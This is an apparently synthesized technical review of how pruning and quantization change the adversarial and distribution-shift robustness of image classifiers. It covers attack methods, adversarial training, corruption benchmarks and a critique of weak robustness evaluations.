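# Adversarial and distribution-shift robustness of compressed neural networks

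## Pruning, quantization and the tests of robustness

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers called weights, adds an offset and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer of an image classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss, a quantity that is large when the correct class gets a low score. ResNet-50, an image classifier common in compression research, has more than 23 million weights and takes up over 95 megabytes (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, 2023).

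Compression makes a neural network smaller, so that it fits on a phone or in a car, or costs less to run on a server. The two main methods are pruning, which deletes weights, and quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A compressed network can match the original on ordinary test images but behave differently on images that an attacker has altered or that were taken in bad weather. Robustness is how well a network keeps its accuracy under such changes. Researchers disagree about how compression affects robustness. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews the experiments on attacks and finds reports of both harm and benefit. The effect depends largely on how the network was compressed and which kind of robustness was measured.

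### Removing weights

Pruning starts from a dense network, the original with all its weights in place. Write θ for the list of its p weights. A mask m is a list of p zeros and ones, and the pruned network uses the products θ ⊙ m, each weight times its own mask entry. A one leaves the weight alone and a zero deletes it. Sparsity s is the fraction of weights that the mask sets to zero, so the number of weights left is

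k = p(1 − s), rounded down.

At 90% sparsity, ResNet-50 keeps about 2.3 million of its 23 million weights. Going from 90% to 99% sparsity removes nine in ten of those, leaving about 230,000.

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor et al., 2024) defines the pruning problem as finding the mask with at most k ones that gives the lowest loss on the training data. Trying every mask is infeasible, because ten weights at 50% sparsity already allow 252 masks and real networks have millions of weights. Practical methods therefore score each weight and delete those with the lowest scores. Magnitude pruning uses the absolute value as the score. Given the weights 0.80, −0.05, 0.30 and −0.60, it keeps 0.80 and −0.60 at 50% sparsity. Other methods estimate how much the loss would change if a weight were removed. Weights can be ranked within each layer or across the whole network, and the resulting masks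 differ because typical weight sizes vary from layer to layer.

Deleting weights changes what a network computes, and further training repairs much of the damage. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, set the pattern that most later work follows: train the network, delete the connections whose weights fall below a threshold, then retrain the remaining connections from their current values. Without retraining, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, began to lose accuracy when about a third of its connections remained; with retraining, it kept its accuracy until only about a tenth remained. Two equally sparse networks can therefore be quite different if only one was retrained.

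One-shot pruning goes through this cycle once. Iterative pruning repeats it, deleting a portion of the weights each time until the network reaches its target. The mask usually stays fixed during retraining, though some methods prune gradually during the original training and keep updating the deleted weights in the background. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this variant as a way for the network to recover from wrong deletions.

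Frankle and Carbin introduced lottery-ticket pruning, which finds a mask by iterative magnitude pruning, resets the surviving weights to their values before training, and trains the sparse network from there. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks with Self-Supervision* (2020) describes a later variant that resets the weights to values from early in training. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that trains no weights and instead searches a large network with random weights for a subnetwork that classifies well.

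Pruning is unstructured if the zeros may fall anywhere. The weight matrices keep their shape, so the network runs faster only on software or hardware that can skip zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters (the small pattern detectors of an image network), channels (the feature maps that filters produce) or attention heads of a language model. The result is an ordinary, narrower network that runs faster on any machine, but removing whole units leaves much less choice about which weights to keep. A compromise, 2:4 sparsity, requires at least two zeros in each group of four consecutive weights, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can exploit.

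### Rounding weights

Quantization keeps every weight but restricts the values it can take. Networks usually train with 16 or 32 bits per number. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage to a quarter, and arithmetic on small integers is also cheaper. The usual scheme is uniform quantization, whose allowed values lie at equal distances from one another. In the simplest version that Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set out, a weight w becomes an integer q and then an approximate weight ŵ:

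q = clip( round(w / s), −2ᵇ⁻¹, 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 )

ŵ = s · q

Here b is the number of bits, and s, which meant sparsity in the previous formulas, is now the scale, the distance between neighbouring allowed values. The clip function replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. A more general version adds an integer offset, the zero-point, so the grid need not be symmetric around zero. This suits activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, because many are never negative.

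With 4 bits and a scale of 0.1, the integers run from −8 to 7, so the allowed weights run from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.537 divided by the scale gives 5.37, which rounds to 5 and is stored as 0.5. The rounding error is 0.037, and for weights inside the range it can never exceed half the scale, 0.05. A weight of 0.93 gives 9.3, which rounds to 9 and is clipped to 7, so it is stored as 0.7, with an error of 0.23. A scale of 0.15 would bring 0.93 inside the range and store it as 0.9, but 0.537 would become 0.6, raising its error to 0.063. A larger scale clips fewer weights but rounds the rest more coarsely, so one unusually large weight can force a coarse grid on all the others. Giving each output channel its own scale reduces this problem.

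A label such as W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The distinction matters for robustness because the rounding errors in the weights are the same for every image, whereas those in the activations depend on the image.

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the values in a trained network without retraining it. Weights can be quantized without any data, but setting the activation ranges generally requires a small calibration set, usually 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images according to Nagel and colleagues. Some PTQ methods also choose whether to round each weight up or down, because the nearest value is not always the one that degrades the network's output least.

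Quantization-aware training (QAT) resumes training and simulates the rounding in every forward pass (each time the network computes an output). It needs labelled data and more time, and it helps mainly at low bit-widths. Rounding also interferes with the gradients that training relies on, which measure how much the loss would change if a weight moved slightly. Moving a weight from 0.537 to 0.538 leaves the stored value at 0.5, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero. At the points where the stored value jumps, the gradient does not exist.

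The standard way round this is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass rounds as usual. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, replaces the staircase of the rounding function by a straight line of slope one:

∂ŵ/∂w = 1 if w lies within the grid's range, and 0 if it lies outside.

Training keeps a full-precision copy of each weight and updates that copy. Many small updates might push the copy from 0.537 past 0.55, which changes the rounded weight from 0.5 to 0.6. The straight-through estimator gives these updates a usable direction, although it does not match the true gradient of rounding, which is zero almost everywhere. Many attacks also rely on gradients, and rounded activations cause the same problem for them, so attackers can use the same estimator.

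### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network err. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of the change δ, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of squared changes. On images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, about 0.031, which is hard to see. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Shifting each value by 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of about 1.74.

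The attacker's task is then a maximization. For an image x with correct label y,

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and x + δ must still be a valid image. If some permitted δ raises another class's score above that of y, the attack has succeeded.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why such tiny changes suffice. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values and every weight has size 0.01. An attacker who moves each pixel by 8/255 (about 0.031) in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If the same pixel changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the typical effect would be about 0.017, or 55 times smaller. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough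 to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) turns the argument into an attack with a single step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, and a single-step attack moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. This takes little compute but is weak wherever the loss surface curves. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, a projection brings it back. For a pixel that started at 0.500 under a budget of 0.031, four upward steps of 0.010 would reach 0.540, and the projection returns it to 0.531. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and repeat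 the procedure from several such points.

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered each image within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value because an attack can miss alterations that would cause an error, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

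Projected gradient descent (PGD) can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of these failures to the attack's fixed step size and others to cross-entropy, the usual loss. When a network assigns almost all probability to the correct class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that it rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one network, dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no decision, made PGD far more effective. The rounding failure is a case of gradient masking, where gradients vanish or mislead even though adversarial examples exist.

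Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. The first is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. The second uses the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, and targets nine different wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls it a popular benchmark and uses it for its own measurements.

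FGSM, PGD and FAB are white-box attacks, which require the network's weights. Black-box attacks, such as Square Attack, only require submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on a surrogate network without querying the target, and these often fool the target too. An obvious surrogate for a compressed network is the dense original, which developers often publish. A pruned network may resist examples crafted on the dense original but still be fooled by examples crafted on itself.

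### Training against attacks

The most dependable defence is adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization, which is the trainer's. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network to generate new adversarial examples, then updates the weights to lower the loss on them. With ten PGD steps per batch, each update requires roughly eleven gradient computations instead of one.

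Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and it seems to need large networks. Mądry and colleagues argued that a decision boundary that keeps its distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and therefore takes more capacity to represent. Because pruning removes capacity, there is a worry that it might reduce robustness before it reduces clean accuracy.

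A network's Lipschitz constant describes its robustness without reference to any particular attack. It is the most by which the output can change per unit of change in the input. If each class score has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the input moves by 0.1, no score can move by more than 0.3. If the top class leads by more than 0.6, no change of that size can alter the predicted class, even if an attacker chooses it. For a chain of layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit for the whole. The constant of a single weight matrix is its operator norm, the most by which it can stretch an input vector. The product is often far above the true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. Pruning and rounding affect this limit because they change the weight matrices and therefore how much they stretch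 their inputs.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Most images that cause errors in a deployed network do not come from an attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual tests for common corruptions, which apply 15 kinds of artificial damage to ordinary test images, each at five severities. Three are types of noise, four are types of blur (including motion and frosted glass), and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The other four alter the contrast, warp the image, pixelate it or compress it as a JPEG. ImageNet-C applies these corruptions to ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C applies them to CIFAR-10. The rules for both discourage training on the corruptions.

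The original score for these sets, mean corruption error, divides a network's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's and averages the 15 ratios. Many papers report average accuracy instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption for each of the four categories, and some papers include these. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, averages over all 19.

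Tests of natural distribution shift use new images instead of damaged old ones.

| Test set | Contents | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C | Ordinary test images, 15 corruptions at 5 severities | Image quality; objects and labels stay the same |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs, 1,000 classes | Very little by design; the photographs are slightly harder |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs, 200 classes | Difficulty: odd scenes, misleading backgrounds |
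| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions, 200 classes | Style: paintings, toys, embroidery, cartoons |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50 drawings for each of 1,000 classes | Colour and most texture disappear |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, including the image source and the instructions for the people who checked the labels. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they attributed to slightly harder images.

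ImageNet-A is a much harder test. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs from public websites and discarded every one that a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers got right. For dragonflies they began with 81,413 images. The filter left 8,925, a second filter for variety left 1,452, and they picked 80 by hand. The photographs are unaltered, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of the set correctly. But a dense ResNet-50 has near-zero accuracy because the images were selected for ResNet-50 errors. A compressed copy of it therefore has little room to do worse, and it could do slightly better just by making different mistakes.

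*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of the kinds of pictures that ImageNet's creators told annotators to exclude. It tests whether a network trained on photographs can recognise, for example, a lighthouse in a cartoon. ImageNet-Sketch tests the same ability using only black-and-white drawings.

### Worst case and average case

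Adversarial accuracy is the share of images a network still classifies correctly after the worst change within a small size limit, while corruption accuracy is its average accuracy under changes chosen without regard to the network. A network can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. If its output changes sharply in one input direction and barely in all others, random noise will almost never push an image far in that direction, but an attacker will target it. Conversely, a network that tolerates every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail in fog, which changes pixels by far more than that.

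Adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift do not always go together. On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255 misclassified 68.6% of the images, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary version. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made predictions markedly steadier under common perturbations.

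On ordinary photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 25.1% and the ordinary one 7.9%. The adversarially trained network was also worse on ImageNet-R, but its error rate rose less between the two sets. It therefore ranks below the ordinary network on absolute error and above it on the increase in error.

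## How adversarial robustness changes as weights are removed

Papers on pruning often state that removing some weights makes a network harder to fool with adversarial attacks, but removing too many makes it easier to fool than the dense original. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) still describes earlier work this way, although it also calls the findings contradictory. For networks trained only on ordinary images, the loss of robustness at high sparsity is well supported. The gain at lower sparsity is small in most experiments, and several of those experiments used attacks that a stronger method would probably outperform.

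### The rise and the fall

Much of the evidence for the curve comes from *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which measures each network's robustness in two ways. The first, r∞, is accuracy under an attack with a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The second, r2, is the average ℓ2 distance an attack has to move an image before the network misclassifies it, counting images the network already gets wrong as zero. For example, if a network misclassifies one of four images, and the other three need changes of size 1, 2 and 3, its r2 is 1.5.

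They measured r∞ with FGSM, a single-step attack, and a randomized version of it. For r2, they used two attacks that look for the smallest successful change. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear around the current image and moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary of that approximation. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack optimizes the image directly, balancing the size of the change against the chance of an error.

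To get networks of different sparsity, Guo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the network, for up to 16 rounds. Five rounds leave about 13% of the weights, and 16 rounds leave less than 0.3%. They did this for ten dense networks of each kind, trained from different random starting weights.

In linear classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, r∞ rose with sparsity but r2 stayed level or fell slightly, so they did not follow the curve on both measures. For a classifier that separates 1s from 7s, the first round of pruning lowered r2 under DeepFool from 2.0103 to 2.0009. This difference between the measures is plausible because an ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, whereas for an ℓ2 attacker the shift is the budget times the weights' Euclidean length. If the weights are 0.80, −0.05,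 0.30 and −0.60, deleting the two smallest in magnitude cuts the sum from 1.75 to 1.40, or 20%, but cuts the length only from 1.045 to 1, or about 4%. Pruning also changes the score on the clean image, and a small reduction there can cancel the benefit of a 4% cut in length.

In nonlinear networks, by contrast, both measures rose together. Guo and colleagues tested LeNet-300-100, which has two hidden fully connected layers, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they tested ResNet-32 and a 14-layer network in the style of VGG, an older family of image classifiers. In all four networks, robustness increased as weights were removed, then dropped sharply once sparsity passed some threshold. Guo and colleagues also derived a bound that predicts the increase from a falling Lipschitz constant. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites a similar result for lottery-ticket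 networks, which outperformed the dense networks they were pruned from under attack at sparsities of up to about 96%.

Robustness also rose and then fell when Guo and colleagues used a training penalty to push more activations to zero, without pruning the weights. In LeNet-300-100, increasing the share of zeros entering the last layer from 45% to 76% raised accuracy under FGSM from 28.6% to 39.9%. At 95% zeros, accuracy was down to 21.0%.

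### Robustness can fall before clean accuracy

People who prune a network usually stop when its clean accuracy begins to drop. Guo and colleagues found that this can be too late, because r2 in particular may fall sharply while clean accuracy still looks normal. In the activation experiment, the sparsest LeNet-5 classified 99.10% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.11% for the least sparse one, but its r2 was 25% lower.

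They also downloaded two heavily compressed networks and compared each with its dense original:

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM (r∞) | Mean distance to error under DeepFool (r2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 0.2663 | 1.3899 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.21% | 0.3823 | 1.1058 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 0.7887 | 2.7226 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.07% | 0.6791 | 1.7383 |

Pruning made LeNet-5 less robust to both FGSM and DeepFool, and the average change needed to fool it shrank by 36%. The LeNet-300-100 results are harder to interpret, because removing 98% of its weights made it much more robust to FGSM but let DeepFool fool it with smaller changes than before.

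Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, found the same order of events in far more experiments. They objected that Guo and colleagues had used only one perturbation budget and one pruning method, so they tested nine methods, four architectures and four budgets for each of three attacks. The methods removed single weights, kernels or whole filters, chosen by size or at random. At each step they trained the network to convergence and removed half of what was left.

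The attacks covered three norms. PGD with 40 steps handled ℓ∞ and C&W handled ℓ2. The third norm, ℓ0, counts how many pixels change, by any amount. For it they used the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after magnitude pruning of single weights across the whole network:

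| Test | Dense | 50% sparse | 75% sparse | 87.5% sparse | 93.75% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.57% | 86.21% | 86.58% | 86.82% | 86.01% |
| ℓ0, budget 70 | 47.66% | 48.44% | 46.17% | 38.67% | 25.08% |
| ℓ2, budget 15 | 47.73% | 46.41% | 48.20% | 47.27% | 39.06% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.5/255 | 55.23% | 56.88% | 56.25% | 52.42% | 42.81% |

At 93.75% sparsity, the pruned network was slightly more accurate than the dense one on clean images but 9 to 23 points less accurate under these attacks. The loss grew with the ℓ∞ budget, from 2.4 points at 0.125/255 to 19 points at 1/255, where accuracy fell from 34.8% to 15.8%. A stronger attack is unlikely to reverse this result, because it would have to find many more new errors in the dense network than in the pruned one.

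The gap between the two accuracies also helps explain an early result that seemed to contradict Guo and colleagues. In *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018) chose the smallest network that kept its clean accuracy. After they removed 98% of its weights in one step and retrained it, their small MNIST network still scored 99.0% on clean images, but its accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 fell from 70.3% to 47.1%. Removing 75% of the filters instead lowered it to 52.8%. Removing 94% of the weights from a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 lowered its accuracy from 66.1% to 54.9% at the smallest attack budget they tried.

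If robustness rises and then falls as weights are removed, these networks may lie beyond the peak. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the equally sparse LeNet-300-100 that Guo and colleagues downloaded did better under FGSM. In one of the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, the reviewer complains that they did not explain the conflict with the earlier workshop papers.

FGSM may also have exaggerated the harm from pruning. Wang, Ding and colleagues also ran a black-box attack, in which the weight-pruned MNIST network scored 59.2% and the dense one 59.6%. Pruning may have made the network's gradients more useful to a single-step attack without making the network much more fragile. Pavlitska and colleagues considered the positive studies better supported, and they believed that Wang, Ding and colleagues' paper went unpublished because its evidence was insufficiently grounded.

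### Whether the rise survives stronger attacks

A weak attack may miss more adversarial examples on a pruned network than on a dense one. If measured robustness improves after pruning, the network may have fewer adversarial examples, or they may just be harder for that attack to find. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither Guo and colleagues nor the main later study reporting a benefit used PGD.

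Wang, Ding and colleagues used a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. The dense network kept 0.3% of its accuracy and the pruned ones 0.0%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.5% and 0.0%. An ordinary network has almost no robustness at budgets this large, so these results don't show whether pruning helps or hurts. If a network does better under FGSM at such a budget, that shows an advantage only against FGSM.

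The r2 results of Guo and colleagues are more reliable because DeepFool and C&W search for the smallest change instead of testing one large budget. These attacks can still overstate robustness if the change they find is larger than necessary. DeepFool evidently had problems on the ResNets, where Guo and colleagues reported that some images were difficult to attack and that later iterations made little sense. The rise is more credible because C&W also showed it, as did the scores they computed with CLEVER, which estimates the smallest harmful change without running an attack. CLEVER also relies on gradients, so it might not reveal gradient masking.

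*Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, contains clearer signs of a failing attack. They proposed pruning as a defence and compressed a seven-layer network sevenfold, to about 86% sparsity, without losing clean accuracy. They then attacked the network on CIFAR-10 with the basic iterative method, which takes several small FGSM steps and is close to PGD, aiming each attack at a chosen wrong class. With a budget of 0.1, pruning cut the attack's success rate from 63.6% to 25.3%. Guo and colleagues cite the paper's 2018 workshop version, which lists Ye as first author.

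But the success rate against the pruned network was only 19.3% with a budget of 0.25. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an attack that works properly cannot succeed less often with it. The C&W results have a similar problem. The attack had no fixed budget in this test and could in principle have turned one image into another, yet it succeeded on only 85.0% of images for the pruned network, compared with 99.5% for the dense one. The remaining 15% must be failures of the search, which ran for 100 iterations, whereas Merkle and colleagues allowed the same attack nine rounds of 5,000 steps. The average change in successful attacks rose from 2.06 for the dense network to 3.55 for the pruned one, so pruning may have helped somewhat, but the short search could also have produced some of that increase.

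Structured pruning has also produced gains, again under a weak attack. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed filters and layers from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on ordinary images. Their gradient attack was FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Removing filters from ResNet-56 raised its accuracy under this attack by 3.00 to 4.29 percentage points, depending on how they ranked the filters, and removing layers raised it by 3.20 points. MobileNetV2 gained 0.64 to 1.44 points, while VGG-16 lost 2.21 points.

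These gains may depend little on the surviving weights. When Jordao and Pedrini trained a network of the pruned shape from new random weights, it gained 3.64 points under one of two training schedules, almost the same as the 3.68 points from fine-tuning. They also deleted one filter at a time without retraining. For about 80% of the filters, deletion improved robustness to FGSM and reduced clean accuracy by no more than one point. This figure counts every improvement, however slight, so it does not show how large the improvements were.

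A stronger attack would very probably remove the pruned network's 4.29-point gain. FGSM reduced the dense ResNet-56 to 21.6% accuracy with a single gradient step. Repeated steps at a similar perturbation budget usually take an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network close to zero, so the pruned network would also have almost no accuracy left.

The small ℓ∞ budgets that Merkle and colleagues used, from 0.125/255 to 1/255, avoid this problem. The dense ResNet-18 kept a third of its accuracy even at the largest budget. They found what they call sweet spots at 50% and 75% sparsity. At 50%, robust accuracy rose by up to 3.36 points under some attacks and fell by at most 1.33 points under others. At 75%, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.25 points to a loss of 2.89. They saw similar sweet spots at intermediate sparsities in the other three architectures.

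These gains are close to the noise. The ResNet-18 figures average five training runs, but each run used only 256 test images, so a gain of one point is two or three images per run. It is safer to conclude that removing half to three quarters of the weights did little harm than that it made the network more robust. Merkle and colleagues also used only gradient-based attacks, assuming that gradient masking is not an issue for pruned networks. The odd success rates in the 2018 defence experiments are a reason to check that assumption with a gradient-free attack.

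Gains were larger under the C&W attack, where at least one way of removing filters beat the dense network even at high compression. At the heaviest pruning, removing filters at random worked better than removing them by size. Merkle and colleagues had no explanation for this and called for more research.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports a much larger benefit. It trains a ResNet-50 on images in several styles, freezes the weights, and then uses a second round of training to learn which weights to keep, favouring those whose gradients agree in sign across the styles. On PACS, a seven-class collection that includes photographs and cartoons, the network with 80% sparsity scored 69.3% under PGD with a budget of 2/255, compared with 35.5% for the dense network. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, the sparse network scored 54.6% at 1/255 and the dense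 network 39.2%, even though the sparse network's clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

A 34-point difference is too large to be noise, but it shrinks quickly as the attack budget grows. At 8/255, the PACS scores were 12.4% and 5.7%, and the sparse network was marginally worse on a style absent from training. The PGD attack took five or ten steps, each half the size of the budget. Croce and Hein identified such coarse, fixed steps as a weakness of PGD, so AutoAttack might reduce the gain substantially. The comparison also covers only one sparsity level, 80%, so it cannot show whether robustness rises and then falls as more weights are removed.

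Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, used a better attack and got the opposite result. Their main attack was AutoPGD, the component of AutoAttack that adapts its step size. They trained networks with increasingly strong penalties that concentrate the weights' total size in a few neurons or filters, which makes the others easy to prune. They set the ℓ∞ budget at 2/255 for ordinarily trained networks. Robust accuracy fell as compressibility rose, in fully connected networks and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and in a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers. In the fully connected networks and the ResNet-18, the ratio of robust to clean accuracy also fell, so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the result.

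This is evidence against the idea that structured sparsity by itself protects a network, but it does not directly test Guo and colleagues' curve. Barsbey and colleagues mostly compared unpruned networks that would be easy to prune, and they focused on whole neurons and filters. They also removed filters from adversarially trained networks, and no pruned version was more robust than the unpruned baseline.

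No one appears to have published a direct test, which would run all four AutoAttack components on ordinarily trained networks at many levels of sparsity. The test would need perturbation budgets well below the usual 8/255, because at that budget these networks have almost no accuracy left to compare.

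## Why sparse and low-rank weights can amplify small perturbations

An attack works when a small change to the input grows enough as it passes through the layers to change which class scores highest. Pruning can affect both how much the change grows and how far apart the scores were before the attack. Some theorists argue that zero weights make a network less sensitive, while others argue that a network becomes more sensitive when most of its weight sits in a few neurons or directions. Both can be right, because weights can be sparse without being concentrated.

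### The margin and the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a network assigns an image to class A, and let m be the margin, the score of A minus the score of B. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of that difference. A perturbation δ can lower the difference by at most L‖δ‖, so A stays ahead of B as long as

‖δ‖ < m / L.

No perturbation smaller than the smallest such ratio over all the other classes can change the prediction. An attacker may need a much larger perturbation, since the slope need not stay at its steepest all the way to the decision boundary. L can also be local, valid only in a region around the image, as long as the guarantee is limited to that region.

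Halving every weight and offset in the last layer halves both the margin m and L without changing any decision. Small weights alone therefore do not make a network robust. Robustness depends on how large L is relative to m.

Computing L exactly is infeasible for most networks, so the theory usually works with the product of the layers' operator norms, which is an upper limit on it. The common nonlinear function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, never enlarges a difference and so adds nothing to the product. The operator norm depends on how one measures the perturbation:

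- For ℓ2 perturbations it is the spectral norm, the largest of the matrix's singular values. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions.
- For ℓ∞ perturbations it is the largest absolute row sum. Each row holds the weights entering one neuron.

Deleting a weight can increase a matrix's spectral norm, even though it never increases an absolute row sum. Take the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose spectral norm is 1.414. Replacing the −1 with zero raises the norm to 1.618, while the largest absolute row sum stays at 2. The original matrix maps the input (0.851, 0.526) to (1.376, 0.325), with the −1 cancelling much of the second component. Without the −1, the output is (1.376, 0.851), which is longer.

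### What random zeros guarantee

The best-known argument that sparsity helps is a theorem of Guo and colleagues. They keep the weights fixed and let chance decide which ones to delete, with probability αⱼ for each weight in hidden layer j, independently of the others. The average local Lipschitz constant then satisfies

E[L] ≤ c · (1 − η),

where c depends only on the unpruned weights and η increases with every αⱼ. More zeros mean a lower ceiling on the average sensitivity.

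Pruning can raise the sensitivity L even as it lowers the upper bound on L given by the product of the layers' spectral norms. Suppose one positive input feeds two hidden neurons through weights of 1, and the output subtracts the second neuron from the first. The two cancel, so L is 0. If one of the input weights is deleted, the output changes by as much as the input does, so L rises to 1, while the product of the spectral norms drops from 2 to 1.41. If each input weight independently has a 50% chance of deletion, exactly one survives half the time, and the average L is 0.5, compared with 0 in the dense network.

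The guaranteed reduction also seems to be tiny. In Guo and colleagues' proof sketch, η comes from the chance that random deletion switches off every neuron in the last hidden layer, so the scores would no longer depend on the image. In a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each, with half the inputs inactive and 90% sparsity, the chance that a given neuron has no active input left is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the neurons are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 lose their active inputs is below 1 in 10²²⁰.

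A simpler calculation gives a larger drop. Randomly deleting 90% of a matrix's weights cuts the sum of their squares to a tenth on average, so the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of that sum, falls to about 32% of its original value. The spectral norm can't exceed the Frobenius norm, so this also lowers an upper bound on the spectral norm. But the deletion also shrinks the scores and therefore the margins.

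The theorem's conditions also do not match the networks that Guo and colleagues measured. They pruned by magnitude, which keeps the large weights, so it lowers the norms less than random deletion would. They then retrained, which changes the surviving weights and the margins. The theorem's upper bound only falls as sparsity grows, so it cannot explain the loss of robustness they measured at high sparsity, which they attributed to lost capacity.

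Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument from the product of layer norms in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*. They conclude that a network should be more robust when its weights are closer to zero and when fewer of them are nonzero. The first conclusion has the problem with margins described above. For the second, they set the norm's exponent p to 0, which turns the norm into a count of nonzero weights, but their theorem covers only p = 2 and p = ∞.

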